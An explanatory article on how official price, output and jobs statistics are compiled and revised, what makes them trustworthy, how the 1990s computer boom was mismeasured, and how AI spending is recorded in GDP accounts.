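# Keeping official economic statistics trustworthy during a rapid AI-driven transition

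## How official figures for output, jobs and prices are made

Official statistics are figures that a public body produces under published methods and releases on a fixed calendar. The best known are gross domestic product (GDP), the unemployment rate and the consumer price index. Three agencies produce most official economic statistics in the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) covers jobs and prices, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles GDP, and the Census Bureau runs many of the surveys that the other two depend on. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) does nearly all of this work.

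The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, watches inflation and unemployment when it sets interest rates. Federal benefits and tax brackets rise with the consumer price index, as do many rents and wages. If AI changes the economy quickly, most people will expect official figures to show faster growth, lost jobs or falling prices. Whether the figures would show such changes soon enough for anyone to act depends on how statistical agencies make them.

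### Prices

The consumer price index (CPI) measures the average change in the prices that urban consumers pay for a basket of goods and services. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) builds it from a series of surveys. It first picks a sample of urban areas, then uses a survey of household spending to decide how much weight each item gets and which shops to visit. Finally, it collects prices, using a separate sample for housing. The full design covers 75 areas, and BLS staff collect most prices by visit or telephone and some from websites. They collect fuel prices every month in all areas. They collect most other prices every month in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago, and every second month elsewhere.

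BLS then averages the price changes, weighting each by its share of household spending. If households spend a third of their budget on rent, and rents rise 6 percent while other prices stay the same, the index rises 2 percent.

Some prices are always missing, because a shop has closed or an item is out of stock. BLS fills the gap with an estimate made from other data, called imputation. Its page on *Imputation* describes two methods for goods and services. BLS can assume that the missing price moved like prices of the same kind of item in the same area, or it can carry last month's price forward. Both methods are reasonable for a few items, but they become a problem when the gaps are large, as they were after the government shutdown of October 2025, when BEA had to impute the BLS prices it needed for its own price index.

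Products also change between visits. When a shop replaces last year's laptop with a faster one at the same price, BLS has to judge how much of that price is due to the improvement. This step, called quality adjustment, separates a change in the product from a pure change in price.

### Output

GDP is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) assembles it from business surveys, tax records, government accounts and data bought from companies. In *Threats to Headline Economic Statistics* (Brookings Institution, 2026), the economist David Johnson counts over 300 sources for the national accounts. About a third come from the private sector and perhaps another third from state and local government.

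Most of these sources record money, so they yield nominal output, in the prices of the day. To get real output, BEA has to remove the change in prices, using a price index that in this role goes by the name of deflator. The three quantities fit together in an identity:

(1 + nominal growth) = (1 + real growth) × (1 + price change)

When rates are small, nominal growth is roughly real growth plus the change in prices. According to BEA's third estimate, nominal GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025, and real GDP grew at 0.5 percent. Dividing 1.042 by 1.005 gives 1.037, so prices rose at an annual rate of about 3.7 percent.

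BEA calculates real growth from data on spending and prices, so any error in the price index causes an opposite error in real growth. Suppose prices really rose 2.7 percent in that quarter, and the index overstated inflation because it missed some improvement in what people were buying. With the same spending, real growth would have been about 1.5 percent, three times the published rate. Real GDP can therefore miss the contribution of a new technology even when sales are counted correctly.

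BEA also publishes gross domestic income (GDI), which provides a partial check on GDP. Every sale is income to someone, so adding up wages, profits and other incomes should give the same total as GDP. The two measures can differ because they draw on different source data, each with its own gaps. In the fourth quarter of 2025, real GDI grew 2.6 percent, while real GDP grew 0.5 percent. BEA's published average of the two grew 1.5 percent. These figures leave it unclear whether the economy nearly stalled that quarter.

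### Jobs

The monthly jobs report combines two surveys, which BLS's *Employment Situation Technical Note* describes in detail. For the first, the Census Bureau interviews a sample of about 60,000 households for BLS. Anyone who did paid work in the reference week, usually the one containing the 12th of the month, counts as employed. People count as unemployed if they had no work that week, were available for work, and had actively looked for it in the previous four weeks. People on temporary layoff who expect to be recalled need not have looked. Receiving unemployment benefits does not affect whether someone counts as unemployed. The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people as a share of the employed and unemployed combined, so someone who stops looking for work is no longer counted in it.

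For the second survey, BLS asks roughly 119,000 businesses and government agencies how many people were on their payrolls. These employers account for about 26 percent of nonfarm payroll jobs, and the headline number of jobs gained or lost comes from their answers. The two surveys are designed to measure different things. A person with two jobs counts once in the household survey and twice in the payroll survey. A copywriter who loses a staff job and starts freelancing the same week drops out of the payroll count but does not raise the unemployment rate.

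Both results carry sampling error, the difference between a sample's estimate and the true value that arises by chance from who was in the sample. BLS puts the 90 percent confidence interval for the monthly payroll change at about plus or minus 122,000 jobs. The agency is estimating a small difference between two very large totals, and 122,000 is less than a tenth of one percent of total payrolls, which BLS counted at 157.5 million in March 2025. Even so, an error of that size can leave it unclear whether employment rose or fell. BLS's first estimate for November 2026 was a loss of 6,000 jobs, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Allowing for sampling error alone, that estimate is compatible with anything from a loss of 128,000 to a gain of 116,000.

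The interval also accounts only for chance, not for people who were sampled and did not answer. The share who do answer, called the response rate, has been falling for years. For the payroll survey, it fell from about 58 percent before 2020 to 43 percent in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions* (2025), a briefing by Congress's research staff. For the household survey, Johnson reports a record low of 64 percent in November 2025.

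How much harm does this do? A low response rate distorts the result only if the people who decline differ from those who reply, and studies that test for this often find little distortion. One piece of research that Johnson describes linked the household survey to tax records. It found no bias in reported incomes before the pandemic and an upward bias since 2020, for which the Census Bureau now publishes corrected weights. So the damage is real in places, but nobody can read it off the response rate. Researchers found it here only because tax records happened to exist for comparison. (Britain's equivalent survey fell so far that ONS suspended its normal publication in 2023.)

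### Why first estimates change

BLS could avoid most revisions by waiting. It publishes early because users want the earliest look they can get, according to its page on *Revisions*. The first payroll estimate is based on only 10 to 16 days of data collection. In 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service, 60.4 percent of participating employers had reported by the first estimate, 89 percent by the second a month later, and 90.9 percent by the third.

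Late replies can change the estimate a great deal. In an invented example, a country has 160 million jobs and its statistics agency surveys 1,000 firms with 100 workers each. By the first deadline 600 firms have replied, and their combined employment has risen from 60,000 to 60,060, or 0.1 percent. The agency applies that rate to the whole country and announces 160,000 new jobs. A month later the other 400 firms reply, and their employment has fallen from 40,000 to 39,960. Employment across the full sample has therefore risen from 100,000 to 100,020, or 0.02 percent, and the agency lowers its estimate to 32,000 new jobs.

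The firms' reports were accurate and the arithmetic was correct both times. The first estimate relied on the assumption that non-responding firms were doing about as well as the others, and 40 lost jobs among 40,000 were enough to make that assumption wrong.

Most real revisions are smaller than this, but they can still erase nearly all of a month's reported gain. In the latest revisions, BLS cut its September 2026 figure from 60,000 jobs to 3,000 and October's from 165,000 to 144,000 (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Payroll Data Put Combined September-October Gain at 147,000*). Since 2003, the average gap between the first and third estimates has been 51,000 jobs, counting increases and decreases alike. The average change has been an increase of 9,000, so first estimates have if anything run slightly low, which is hard to reconcile with a habit of flattering whoever is in office. Late replies do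 follow some pattern, though, because government employers often report late. They accounted for nearly half of the unusually large revisions that BLS announced in August 2025.

Recalculating the seasonal adjustment, which removes regular swings such as the end of the school year, also changes the figures for recent months. Then once a year BLS makes a benchmark revision, replacing its March survey estimate with a near-complete count from the unemployment insurance tax records that almost all employers must file. Over ten years these revisions have averaged 0.2 percent of employment, whether up or down. The March 2025 revision was much larger and lowered the estimate by 862,000 jobs, or 0.5 percent, according to BLS's *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026). BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) gives a preliminary revision of 79,000 fewer jobs for March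 2026, and the final figure is due in February 2027.

Benchmark errors arise partly because the payroll sample cannot include firms that opened last month, and firms that have closed do not reply. BLS handles this partly by assuming that jobs at closed firms followed the same trend as at surviving ones, on the reasoning that jobs lost in closures roughly offset jobs created at new firms. It also uses a statistical model fitted to the past five years. The Congressional Research Service notes that the modeling generally improves the first estimates but can make them worse in periods of rapid change, up or down. The largest downward and upward revisions since 2003 fit that warning. The figure for March 2020, when the pandemic struck, was revised down by 672,000 jobs, and the figure for November 2021, during the recovery, was revised up by 437,000. If AI caused firms to open and close at an unfamiliar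 pace, the first payroll figures would be least reliable during the period when people most wanted them.

GDP goes through the same process more slowly. BEA publishes an advance estimate about 30 days after the quarter ends, a second at 60 days and a third at 90, followed by annual updates and a comprehensive one about every five years. For the last quarter of 2025, the estimate of real growth went from 1.4 to 0.7 to 0.5 percent. For the second quarter of 2026, it started at 1.5 percent and had reached 2.2 percent by October (BEA, *GDP Price Index*, 2026). In *The Reliability of BEA Statistics*, BEA (2026) calculates that the change from the advance to the third estimate averaged 0.52 percentage points between 2000 and 2024, and has more than halved since the early 2010s. This is encouraging, but BEA is assessing its own work, and the comparison stops at 90 days, before tax records and other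 slow sources arrive.

### What makes a figure trustworthy

People who call a statistic trustworthy can mean at least four things. It may be accurate, meaning close to the quantity it is supposed to measure, without systematic bias. It may be independent, meaning that professionals chose the method, content and release date without political direction. Its method may be transparent, so that outsiders can see how the number was produced and what is wrong with it. And the public may believe it. These meanings are easy to confuse because statistics from a well-run system tend to be trustworthy in all four senses.

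*Principles and Practices for a Federal Statistical Agency* (National Academies, 2025), now in its eighth edition, is the standard American statement of a statistical agency's obligations. Its five principles are relevance to policy, credibility with users, the trust of the public and of data providers, independence from undue outside influence, and continual improvement. Its examples of undue influence include dictating an agency's methods, hurrying or delaying a release around an election, altering findings, rewriting a press release to favor one view, and creating political posts with authority over an agency's data.

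Several rules protect official statistics from political interference. The BLS commissioner must be professionally qualified and confirmed by the Senate, and serves a fixed term. The fixed term did not prevent President Trump from firing the commissioner in August 2025. A directive from the White House budget office requires agencies to publish 36 principal economic indicators on dates set in advance, and a newer regulation requires government departments to support the statistical agencies inside them. Both are the executive branch's own rules, so they offer limited protection against a determined president.

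A figure can have one of the four qualities and lack another. In *How Can We Improve Trust in Federal Economic Statistics?*, another of the Brookings papers, Michael Horrigan (2026) recalls that President Eisenhower announced favorable unemployment figures ahead of the elections of 1954, 1956 and 1958, before fixed release dates became standard. The numbers may have been accurate, but their timing was political. In the case of the British survey, ONS was independent and open about the problem, but the estimates were still too poor to publish as usual. Horrigan also points out that local development organizations buy private data on their areas although the sellers keep their methods secret, so people can believe figures that aren't transparent.

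Transparency does not guarantee trust. BLS publishes its methods in detail, but it dropped the commissioner's written statement from the monthly report after January 2023, and Horrigan thinks it therefore missed a chance to explain the 2025 revisions in plain terms. Surveys by the research organization NORC, cited in Brookings' *Restoring trust in economic statistics*, show the share of Americans who trust federal statistics falling from 57 to 50 percent between June 2025 and February 2026. Among people who have used the statistics, trust held at about 80 percent. Johnson concludes that getting more people to use them would raise trust. That may be right, but people who use federal data probably differ from those who don't in other ways too, and the surveys cannot show whether using the data is what makes people trust it.

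Statistical agencies also need public trust because most of their surveys are voluntary. If people stop trusting an agency, some of them will stop answering, and its figures can become less accurate.

### Two demands from AI

Gaps in the official data make it hard to measure how AI is affecting employment in particular occupations. Brookings' *Measuring a dynamic economy* notes that the payroll and job-turnover figures sort workers by industry, not occupation, and that the large BLS survey of occupations does not support reliable comparisons over time. The household survey records occupations, but its sample of 60,000 households includes few people in any one of them. As a result, official statistics cannot firmly establish whether the country employs fewer customer service agents than it did last year. One remedy under discussion is to add each worker's occupation to the wage records that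 employers already file for unemployment insurance.

The second demand is to use AI in producing the figures. Agencies already use it to code job titles into standard occupations, which clerks used to do by hand. In a Census Bureau pilot that Horrigan describes, a language model converted Amazon's internal records into survey answers and cut the company's reporting work from hundreds of hours a quarter to 20 minutes. The National Academies add the condition that an agency have enough staff and computing to keep the old methods running while it tests the new ones. That is expensive, and most of the agencies have been losing funding and staff.

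## The computer boom of the 1990s, measured late

Statistical agencies have already had to measure one fast-improving technology, the computer, and for years its effects barely showed in their figures. *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that US labor productivity, or output per hour of work, rose 3.4 percent a year between 1948 and 1973 but only 1.2 percent a year between 1979 and 1997. Businesses were buying computers throughout the second period. The economist Robert Solow wrote in the New York Times Book Review in July 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this the Solow paradox.

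Triplett (1999), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, assessed the usual explanations for the paradox. One was that computers made up too small a share of GDP and of the capital stock to have much effect on growth. This fits the figures in Brent Moulton's essay *GDP and the Digital Economy* (about 2000), which put private investment in information-processing equipment and software at only 4.4 percent of GDP even in 1999. Another was that computers were raising output but the statistical agencies were failing to count the increase.

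### What the revisions showed

Productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, but the official figures did not show it at first. *Productivity Measurement and Monetary Policymaking During the 1990s* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2005) compares the estimates that policymakers had at the time with later ones. In 1995 the White House's Council of Economic Advisers projected productivity growth of 1.2 percent a year through 2002, extrapolating from an average of 1.4 percent since 1973. The first figures for 1995 and 1996 were in line with that forecast. The revised figures show that growth had started to rise even before 1995. By 2001 the Council had raised its projection to 2.3 percent, which was still too low. Business-sector productivity grew an average of 3.1 percent a year from 1995 to 2005, according to *The Measure of Economies* (Reinsdorf, 2024).

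Two studies that Anderson and Kliesen summarize attribute about three-fifths of the late-1990s acceleration in productivity to workers having more capital to work with, and about four-fifths of that extra capital to information and communications technology. Together, these shares imply that investment in this technology accounted for nearly half of the acceleration. The studies also attribute about half of the remaining gain, which came from greater efficiency, to the technology sector, mainly to better ways of making semiconductors. These shares are less certain than the acceleration itself because they depend on price indexes for chips and computers. For example, part of the apparent plunge in chip prices in 1997 probably came from a change in the source of the price data.

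Federal Reserve officials had to set interest rates while the figures were wrong. Some feared that the economy was overheating and inflation would follow. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, put little confidence in total real GDP, looked at data for individual industries instead, and argued against raising rates too soon. The revised data supported him. His approach would be hard to turn into a rule, though, because companies make optimistic claims about a new technology whether or not it is raising productivity, and computers were already a common sight in 1987, years before productivity growth picked up.

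### How quality adjustment works

Agencies can adjust for quality in more than one way, and the choice can change the figures a great deal. Suppose a shop sells a computer for $1,000 one year and replaces it the next year with a model that costs the same and runs twice as fast. If the shop sells as many computers as before, an agency that treats the two models as the same product records no change in price or real output and misses the doubling in speed.

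Agencies usually avoid this with the matched-model method, which compares prices only for models on sale in both years. Suppose those models became 10 percent cheaper. The agency assumes that the discontinued $1,000 computer would have become 10 percent cheaper too, and so would now cost $900. The new one costs $1,000, and the agency treats the $100 gap as the value of its better quality. The price index for computers falls 10 percent.

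The matched prices will reflect much of the improvement if sellers cut the price of old models as soon as a faster one arrives, but almost none of it if they sell old models at full price until stocks run out.

With the hedonic method, the agency estimates what buyers pay for each feature. It collects the prices and specifications of many computers on sale in the first year and fits an equation to them. In the simplest case, where speed is the only feature, the equation is:

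log(price) = a + b × log(speed)

The number *b* measures how steeply prices rise with speed. If *b* is 0.6, doubling the speed multiplies the price by 2 to the power of 0.6, or about 1.52. The fast computer would therefore have cost about $1,520 in the first year. It costs $1,000 in the second, so its quality-adjusted price has fallen by 34 percent.

| Method | Change in price | Change in real output, if sales in dollars stay the same |
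|---|---|---|
| Treat the two models as identical | 0% | 0% |
| Matched model, other models 10% cheaper | −10% | +11% |
| Hedonic, *b* = 0.6 | −34% | +52% |
| Hedonic, *b* = 1 | −50% | +100% |

The shop's receipts are the same in every row. The example is invented, but agencies face this choice with any product that improves quickly, including an AI subscription whose price stays fixed while its model gets better.

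### Computers in GDP

BEA had no adequate price index for computers until December 1985, when it introduced one it had built with IBM researchers. Moulton reports that measured real growth rose significantly as a result. Measured this way, real sales of computers grew between 44 and 55 percent a year from 1995 to 1999. They added 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points to annual GDP growth, up from 0.1 to 0.2 points in the years before.

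The new index also made an old flaw much worse. BEA valued each year's output at the prices of a fixed base year. Suppose an economy starts with $10 of computers and $90 of everything else. Computers then become 90 percent cheaper, and people buy ten times as many, so they still spend $10 on them. At base-year prices, those computers count as $100. If the number of computers now doubles and nothing else changes, output grows by 53 percent at base-year prices but by 10 percent at the prices people are paying.

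This error, a side effect of an improvement BEA had made, overstated real growth by as much as a percentage point. BEA took a decade to address it, switching in January 1996 to chain-type indexes, which use the prices of the two years under comparison.

Services were harder to measure because BEA had no good price index for many banks and business services, and it estimated their real output from hours worked or from the cost of inputs. If a consulting firm's output is estimated from its consultants' hours, measured output per hour cannot grow, however useful their computers are. Industries with missing or very recent price indexes made up nearly 15 percent of GDP in 1997, up from 8.5 percent in 1977, and the largest of them were heavy users of computers.

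### The Boskin Commission

In January 1995 Greenspan told the Senate Finance Committee that the consumer price index overstated inflation by about one percentage point a year. The committee then appointed a panel of economists under Michael Boskin to investigate. Just under a third of federal spending rose automatically with the index, so an error of that size would be expensive.

The Boskin Commission's *Toward A More Accurate Measure Of The Cost Of Living* (1996) estimated the upward bias in the consumer price index at 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. The largest part, 0.60 points, came from new and improved products. New products often become much cheaper in their first years, and an agency that adds them to its index late misses the fall in price. The price of a video recorder, for example, fell from $1,000 in the late 1970s to $200 by the mid-1980s.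 BLS did not plan to include cellular phones until 1998, partly because it classified telephones under housing.

Another 0.40 points came from substitution. When beef becomes more expensive, people buy more chicken, and a fixed-basket index does not capture the change. The panel put the bias from switching between categories of goods at 0.15 points, and from switching within them, such as from one kind of apple to another, at 0.25 points. The last 0.10 points came from shoppers moving to discount stores, because BLS was in effect assuming that lower prices there reflected worse service.

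BLS largely accepted the panel's findings on substitution, which relied mostly on the agency's own research. The panel's estimate for quality was much more open to dispute. John Greenlees, who ran the index at the time, writes in *The BLS Response to the Boskin Commission Report* that the panel built it from many rough estimates with little firm evidence. An article in The New York Review of Books reported that some economists thought BLS might already be overestimating improvements in quality. Robert Gordon, a member of the panel, thought instead that it had understated the bias. He concluded in *The Boskin Commission Report* (2006) that the panel should have said 1.2 to 1.3 points, and that the bias had since fallen to about 0.8. Gordon was reviewing his own work, but Moulton, who spent 32 years in the statistical agencies, later put the current bias at a similar 0.85 points, according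 to Brookings' *Measuring inflation*.

In January 1999 BLS began averaging most prices within a category with a geometric mean. If one kind of apple doubles in price and another halves, the ordinary average is a rise of 25 percent, while the geometric mean shows no change, which is closer to what shoppers experience if they switch to the cheaper kind. BLS expected this to lower measured inflation by 0.2 percentage points a year. From 2002 it updated the spending weights every two years instead of roughly every ten. It also began publishing a second, chained index that allows for switching between categories. In its early years, the chained index mostly rose about 0.3 points a year more slowly than the main one. Benefits and tax brackets stayed tied to the old indexes unless Congress changed the law.

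BLS extended the hedonic method to personal computers in 1998 and televisions in 1999. The effect on total inflation was small, because these products had little weight in the index and the results were often close to those of the usual method. Greenlees adds that BLS's price samples are often too small for hedonic equations, and that the method is hard to apply to services, where households spend much of their money.

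The remaining bias still makes real growth look too low. Reinsdorf cites Moulton's estimates that business output growth was understated by 1.08 percentage points a year in 1996 and 0.53 points in 2021, with wide ranges around both. Mismeasurement therefore seems a poor explanation for the later slowdown, in which productivity growth fell from 3.1 percent a year to 1.2 percent in 2011–2019, because the error would have had to grow and it seems to have halved.

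### The productivity J-curve

Measured productivity can also lag because firms have to reorganize before a new technology makes them more productive. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve. For example, a firm whose 100 workers make $10 million of goods a year might buy an AI system and assign ten of them to redesign production around it. If output falls to $9 million, measured productivity falls 10 percent. The ten workers are building something of lasting value, but national accountants generally do not record a new way of running a factory as investment, as they would a new factory.

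The next year all 100 workers return to production and make $11 million. Measured productivity is now 22 percent above its low point. Some of that gain is a return on the redesign, but it all looks like efficiency because nobody recorded the redesign as capital. The figures are too low while firms are investing and too high once the investment pays off.

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in manufacturing. They worked with the Census Bureau to add questions on AI to its 2021 survey of management practices, which 68 percent of sampled plants answered. They then linked the answers to the plants' production data. They also followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms through census records and a survey of AI use in 2017. About 23 percent of plants reported using some AI by 2021, mostly machine vision, forecasting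 and similar tools, since the data predate the spread of large language models.

The researchers scored each plant on how much AI it used. Plants that scored one standard deviation higher had 1.33 percent lower total factor productivity, which is output relative to labor and capital combined. Because plants that choose AI may differ from others in other ways, the researchers also used a statistical technique that isolates plants whose adoption depended on having AI skills on site. The estimated loss for those plants was about 44 percent. The researchers do not consider that figure representative of firms that were ready for AI, and a loss that large should be treated with caution.

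Early adopters that survived went on to grow faster, on average. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2 percent higher labor productivity growth from 2017 to 2021. Older plants suffered most of the early losses, and about half of their losses came from abandoning management practices that had worked well.

McElheran and colleagues, unlike the original account, attribute the productivity dip mainly to real costs and only secondarily to unrecorded investment. The adopters they studied built up unfinished goods, bought robots and shed workers. If the researchers are right, better accounting would remove only part of the dip. However, the paper is preliminary, they do not know exactly when each plant adopted AI, and their performance data stop in 2022.

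### What the Census Bureau has built since

The Census Bureau could not have run this test in the 1990s. *Government Statistics*, a paper from 2000 on the agencies' early work on e-commerce, described the electronic economy as largely undefined in official figures. In an April 2026 talk, the economist and longtime Census official Ron Jarmin said of computers and e-commerce, "we weren't ready then". *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics* (Jarmin, 2026) lists what the bureau built between 2000 and 2020, including a database that tracks businesses over time and another that follows workers across employers. The bureau also got better at linking records, moved surveys online and gave more outside researchers access to its data. During the pandemic it developed short, frequent surveys, one of which now asks firms about AI.

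Jarmin thinks the bureau is in "much better shape than in 1999", and the manufacturing study supports that. He also says that evidence on AI and productivity is still sparse, and that surveys cannot easily establish whether AI caused a firm's results. Most of the improvements on the list help the bureau count firms, workers and technologies. Many of the errors of the 1990s were in prices and the output of services, which BLS and BEA are mainly responsible for measuring.

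## AI in the GDP accounts and price indexes

Unlike computers in the 1990s, AI has no row of its own in the GDP tables. Businesses buy it as buildings, servers, software, research and monthly subscriptions, and BEA records each purchase with others of its type. To estimate how much AI has added to American growth, analysts have to add up these purchases and decide how much of each to count as AI.

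### Where a dollar spent on AI ends up

Three BEA economists, Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025), use hypothetical examples in *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* to show how the accounts record AI. In one, a phone company pays a software firm $100 for a customer-service program with AI in it. BEA records $100 of investment in software, and GDP rises by $100. If the phone company builds the program itself, spending $50 on research and $50 on programming, BEA still records $100 of investment, half under research and half under software.

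In their last example, a software firm pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and uses it to write a program that sells for $100. GDP again rises by $100. The $25 is an intermediate input, something one business uses up in making what it sells, and the program's price already includes it. The accounts attribute $25 of the $100 to the AI company and $75 to the software firm. If the tool saved the programmers a month of work, the gain is part of the software firm's profits and can't be identified separately.

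*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), describes further cases. Together, the two papers cover most of what people spend on AI.

| Spending | Where it enters US GDP |
|---|---|
| Putting up a data center | Investment in structures |
| Filling it with servers | Investment in computers, less imports |
| Training a new model | Investment in research and development |
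| Buying or writing software with AI in it | Investment in software |
| A household's chatbot subscription | Consumption of services |
| A government department's use of a cloud service | Government consumption |
| A foreign firm's use of a US data center | Exports of computer services |
| A business's chatbot subscription | No direct entry, because it is an intermediate input |
| Free use of a chatbot | No entry, because nobody pays |

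The case in the last row can even lower GDP. When a family replaces a paid tutor with a free chatbot, measured consumption falls, regardless of how much the children learn.

BEA's product categories follow the source data, so their level of detail varies. Highfill and colleagues point out that BEA tracks three types of powered saw blade for woodworking but has a single category for engineering services and none for AI. In Britain, ONS has no industrial classification for data centers. Company accounts don't isolate AI investment well either. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Federal Reserve Board economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) note that Amazon spends more on equipment and property than any other big technology company, but that servers and networking gear made up only about a third of its holdings of these assets at the end of 2025. Much of the rest serves its warehouses and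 deliveries.

### Why BEA subtracts imports

BEA mostly calculates GDP by adding up spending and then taking out what other countries produced:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

If a cloud company buys a $100 server from a factory in Taiwan and pays an American crew $10 to install it, investment rises by $110. Americans produced only $10 of that, so BEA subtracts the $100 import, and GDP rises by $10. The subtraction only removes foreign production already counted in investment, so it is misleading to call imports a drag on growth, as commentators often do.

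This matters a great deal for AI because most of the money is spent on hardware made abroad. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a data center costs about $4.5 million per rack of Nvidia's recent AI chips, with the rack itself accounting for two-thirds of that and the building for 5 percent.

Estimates that do not subtract imports can make AI appear to account for nearly all GDP growth. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up 4 percent of GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of its growth (Fortune, 2025). Without AI, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and Furman guessed that the extra growth elsewhere might have made up about half of the lost growth.

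When Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy subtracted imports, the contribution of technology investment to GDP growth in the first quarter of 2025 fell from more than 1 percentage point to almost 0.3. The contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. They estimate that technology investment net of imports accounted for around 20 percent of growth over the nine months, although their rounded quarterly figures give a share closer to 15 percent. Consumer spending added 0.4, 1.7 and 2.4 points in the same quarters. When they added up the output of the technology industries instead of spending on equipment, the contributions were somewhat larger, at 0.5 points in the first quarter and 0.7 in the second.

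Soto and colleagues extend the estimates into 2026. They calculate each item's contribution to growth as roughly its share of GDP in the previous quarter times its real growth, so an item that is 1 percent of GDP and grows at an annual rate of 20 percent adds 0.2 points. They include software, data centers, power facilities and computers, then subtract net imports of computers and parts. According to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), the total for the last quarter of 2025 was 0.75 points before subtracting imports and 0.14 after. For the first quarter of 2026, it was 0.73 points after subtracting 0.45 for imports.

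GDP grew at an annual rate of 2.1 percent in that first quarter, so AI's share of growth was about a third. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) gave the same fraction in August. Shares of growth are a poor measure of the effect, though, because GDP growth varies so much between quarters. In the last quarter of 2025 GDP grew at only 0.5 percent, so the Fed economists' 0.75 points before imports would be 150 percent of growth. Pantheon Macroeconomics, a forecasting firm, avoided this problem by using a whole year. According to Fortune (2026), it attributed nearly a fifth of 2025 growth, then estimated at 2.2 percent, to AI investment.

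Soto and colleagues call their method imperfect. It counts all software and computers, including ordinary office machines, as well as power lines that serve both factories and data centers. It leaves out communications equipment because that category also includes mobile phone gear. The trade figures combine business and household computers, so the economists scale them by the share of capital goods in trade. Some of these choices raise the estimate and others lower it. Growth has since picked up to an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), but that headline figure does not show how much of the acceleration came from AI.

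### The profit on a chip sold abroad

The import subtraction has a further problem, which makes growth look too low. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States and pays contractors such as TSMC in Taiwan to make them. It usually sells the chips, while they are still abroad, to foreign companies that build servers and sell them to American data centers.

*The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (Epoch AI, 2026) uses hypothetical prices to show how GDP can omit value that Nvidia adds. Nvidia pays $10,000 for a finished chip and sells it to a server maker for $40,000. An American company then pays $50,000 for the chip inside a server. BEA records $50,000 of investment and $50,000 of imports, so the net effect on GDP is zero, even though Nvidia added $30,000 of that value in the United States. Recording a $30,000 export would correct the accounts, but BEA lacks the data to do so. The chip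 reaches the server maker without crossing the US border, so there is no customs record of an export. TSMC pays Nvidia no license fee, so there is no export of intellectual property to record either.

Apple also has its products made abroad, but BEA captures most of the value Apple adds. When Apple sells an iPhone in the United States, it adds its markup after the phone has entered the country, and only the price it paid the factory counts as an import.

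Epoch AI estimates that the gap has recently lowered measured GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year. It uses Nvidia's US operating profit as a rough stand-in for the missing value, though the figure is probably about the right size. It projects that the gap could reach almost 2 points a year by the end of 2028, assuming Nvidia's profits keep growing exponentially. Goldman Sachs had earlier estimated that AI had added $160 billion to the economy since 2022, of which official GDP included $45 billion, according to Fortune (2025).

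Nvidia's profits appear in gross domestic income (GDI), the income-based counterpart of GDP, but they explain little of the difference between the two. In the last quarter of 2025, real GDI grew 2.1 percentage points faster than real GDP, a gap about seven times the size of the Nvidia effect.

International guidelines already told countries to record such sales as exports. BEA considered this in 2014 but did not change the core accounts. The data were hard to get, and objectors had told the White House budget office that counting goods made overseas as American exports would hinder efforts to promote manufacturing at home. Taiwan follows the guidelines and leaves Nvidia's markup out of its GDP, so no country counts it.

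### Korinek and McKelvey's "AI GDP"

The GDP accounts record only what buyers paid for AI. In *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) tried to measure how much AI that money bought. They treat AI as a single sector that covers both running models for users and the research and training behind those models, and they call the sector's total AI GDP. They estimate that it was about $250 billion in 2025, or 0.8 percent of US GDP of around $31 trillion.

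Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate in *Measuring the AI economy* that spending on computing for AI grew by over 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025. Chips also improved, so the raw capacity this money bought, measured in units of one standard Nvidia chip, grew by over 200 percent. Quality-adjusted output grew by over 2,000 percent, and AI GDP, the broader measure, grew by about 2,600 percent.

Spending rose 2.4-fold and capacity threefold, so a dollar bought about 1.25 times as much capacity as the year before. Output rose 21-fold, which leaves a factor of seven for everything that lets a given chip produce more AI. Korinek and McKelvey identify progress in algorithms as the largest of the three forces.

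They measure this last force both by how fast researchers reduce the computing needed for a given level of performance and by the price AI companies charge software developers for a model of a fixed level of performance. On his blog, Conversable Economist, the economist Timothy Taylor reports that the computing needed falls by about two-thirds a year, which is a threefold gain. Multiplied by the threefold increase in capacity, that makes a ninefold gain, well short of 21-fold. The rest presumably comes from the developer prices, which would have to be falling faster than computing needs. Prices can fall because a company has become more efficient or because a competitor has forced it to accept a lower margin, and only the first is technical progress.

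### The same output under different formulas

If BEA accepted growth of 2,000 percent in AI output, the effect on GDP would depend heavily on the index formula. In a simple example, everything except AI stays at $30 trillion, with no change in quantity or price. AI spending grows 140 percent a year, from $43 billion in 2023 to $104 billion in 2024 and $250 billion in 2025. Quality-adjusted AI output rises 21-fold each year, and all of it goes to final buyers.

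| How AI output is valued | GDP growth in 2025 from AI alone |
|---|---|
| Dollars spent, no quality adjustment | 0.5% |
| At 2023 prices | 59% |
| At 2024 prices | 6.9% |
| Chain-type index, linked once a year | 3.8% |
| Chain-type index, linked every quarter | 1.8% |

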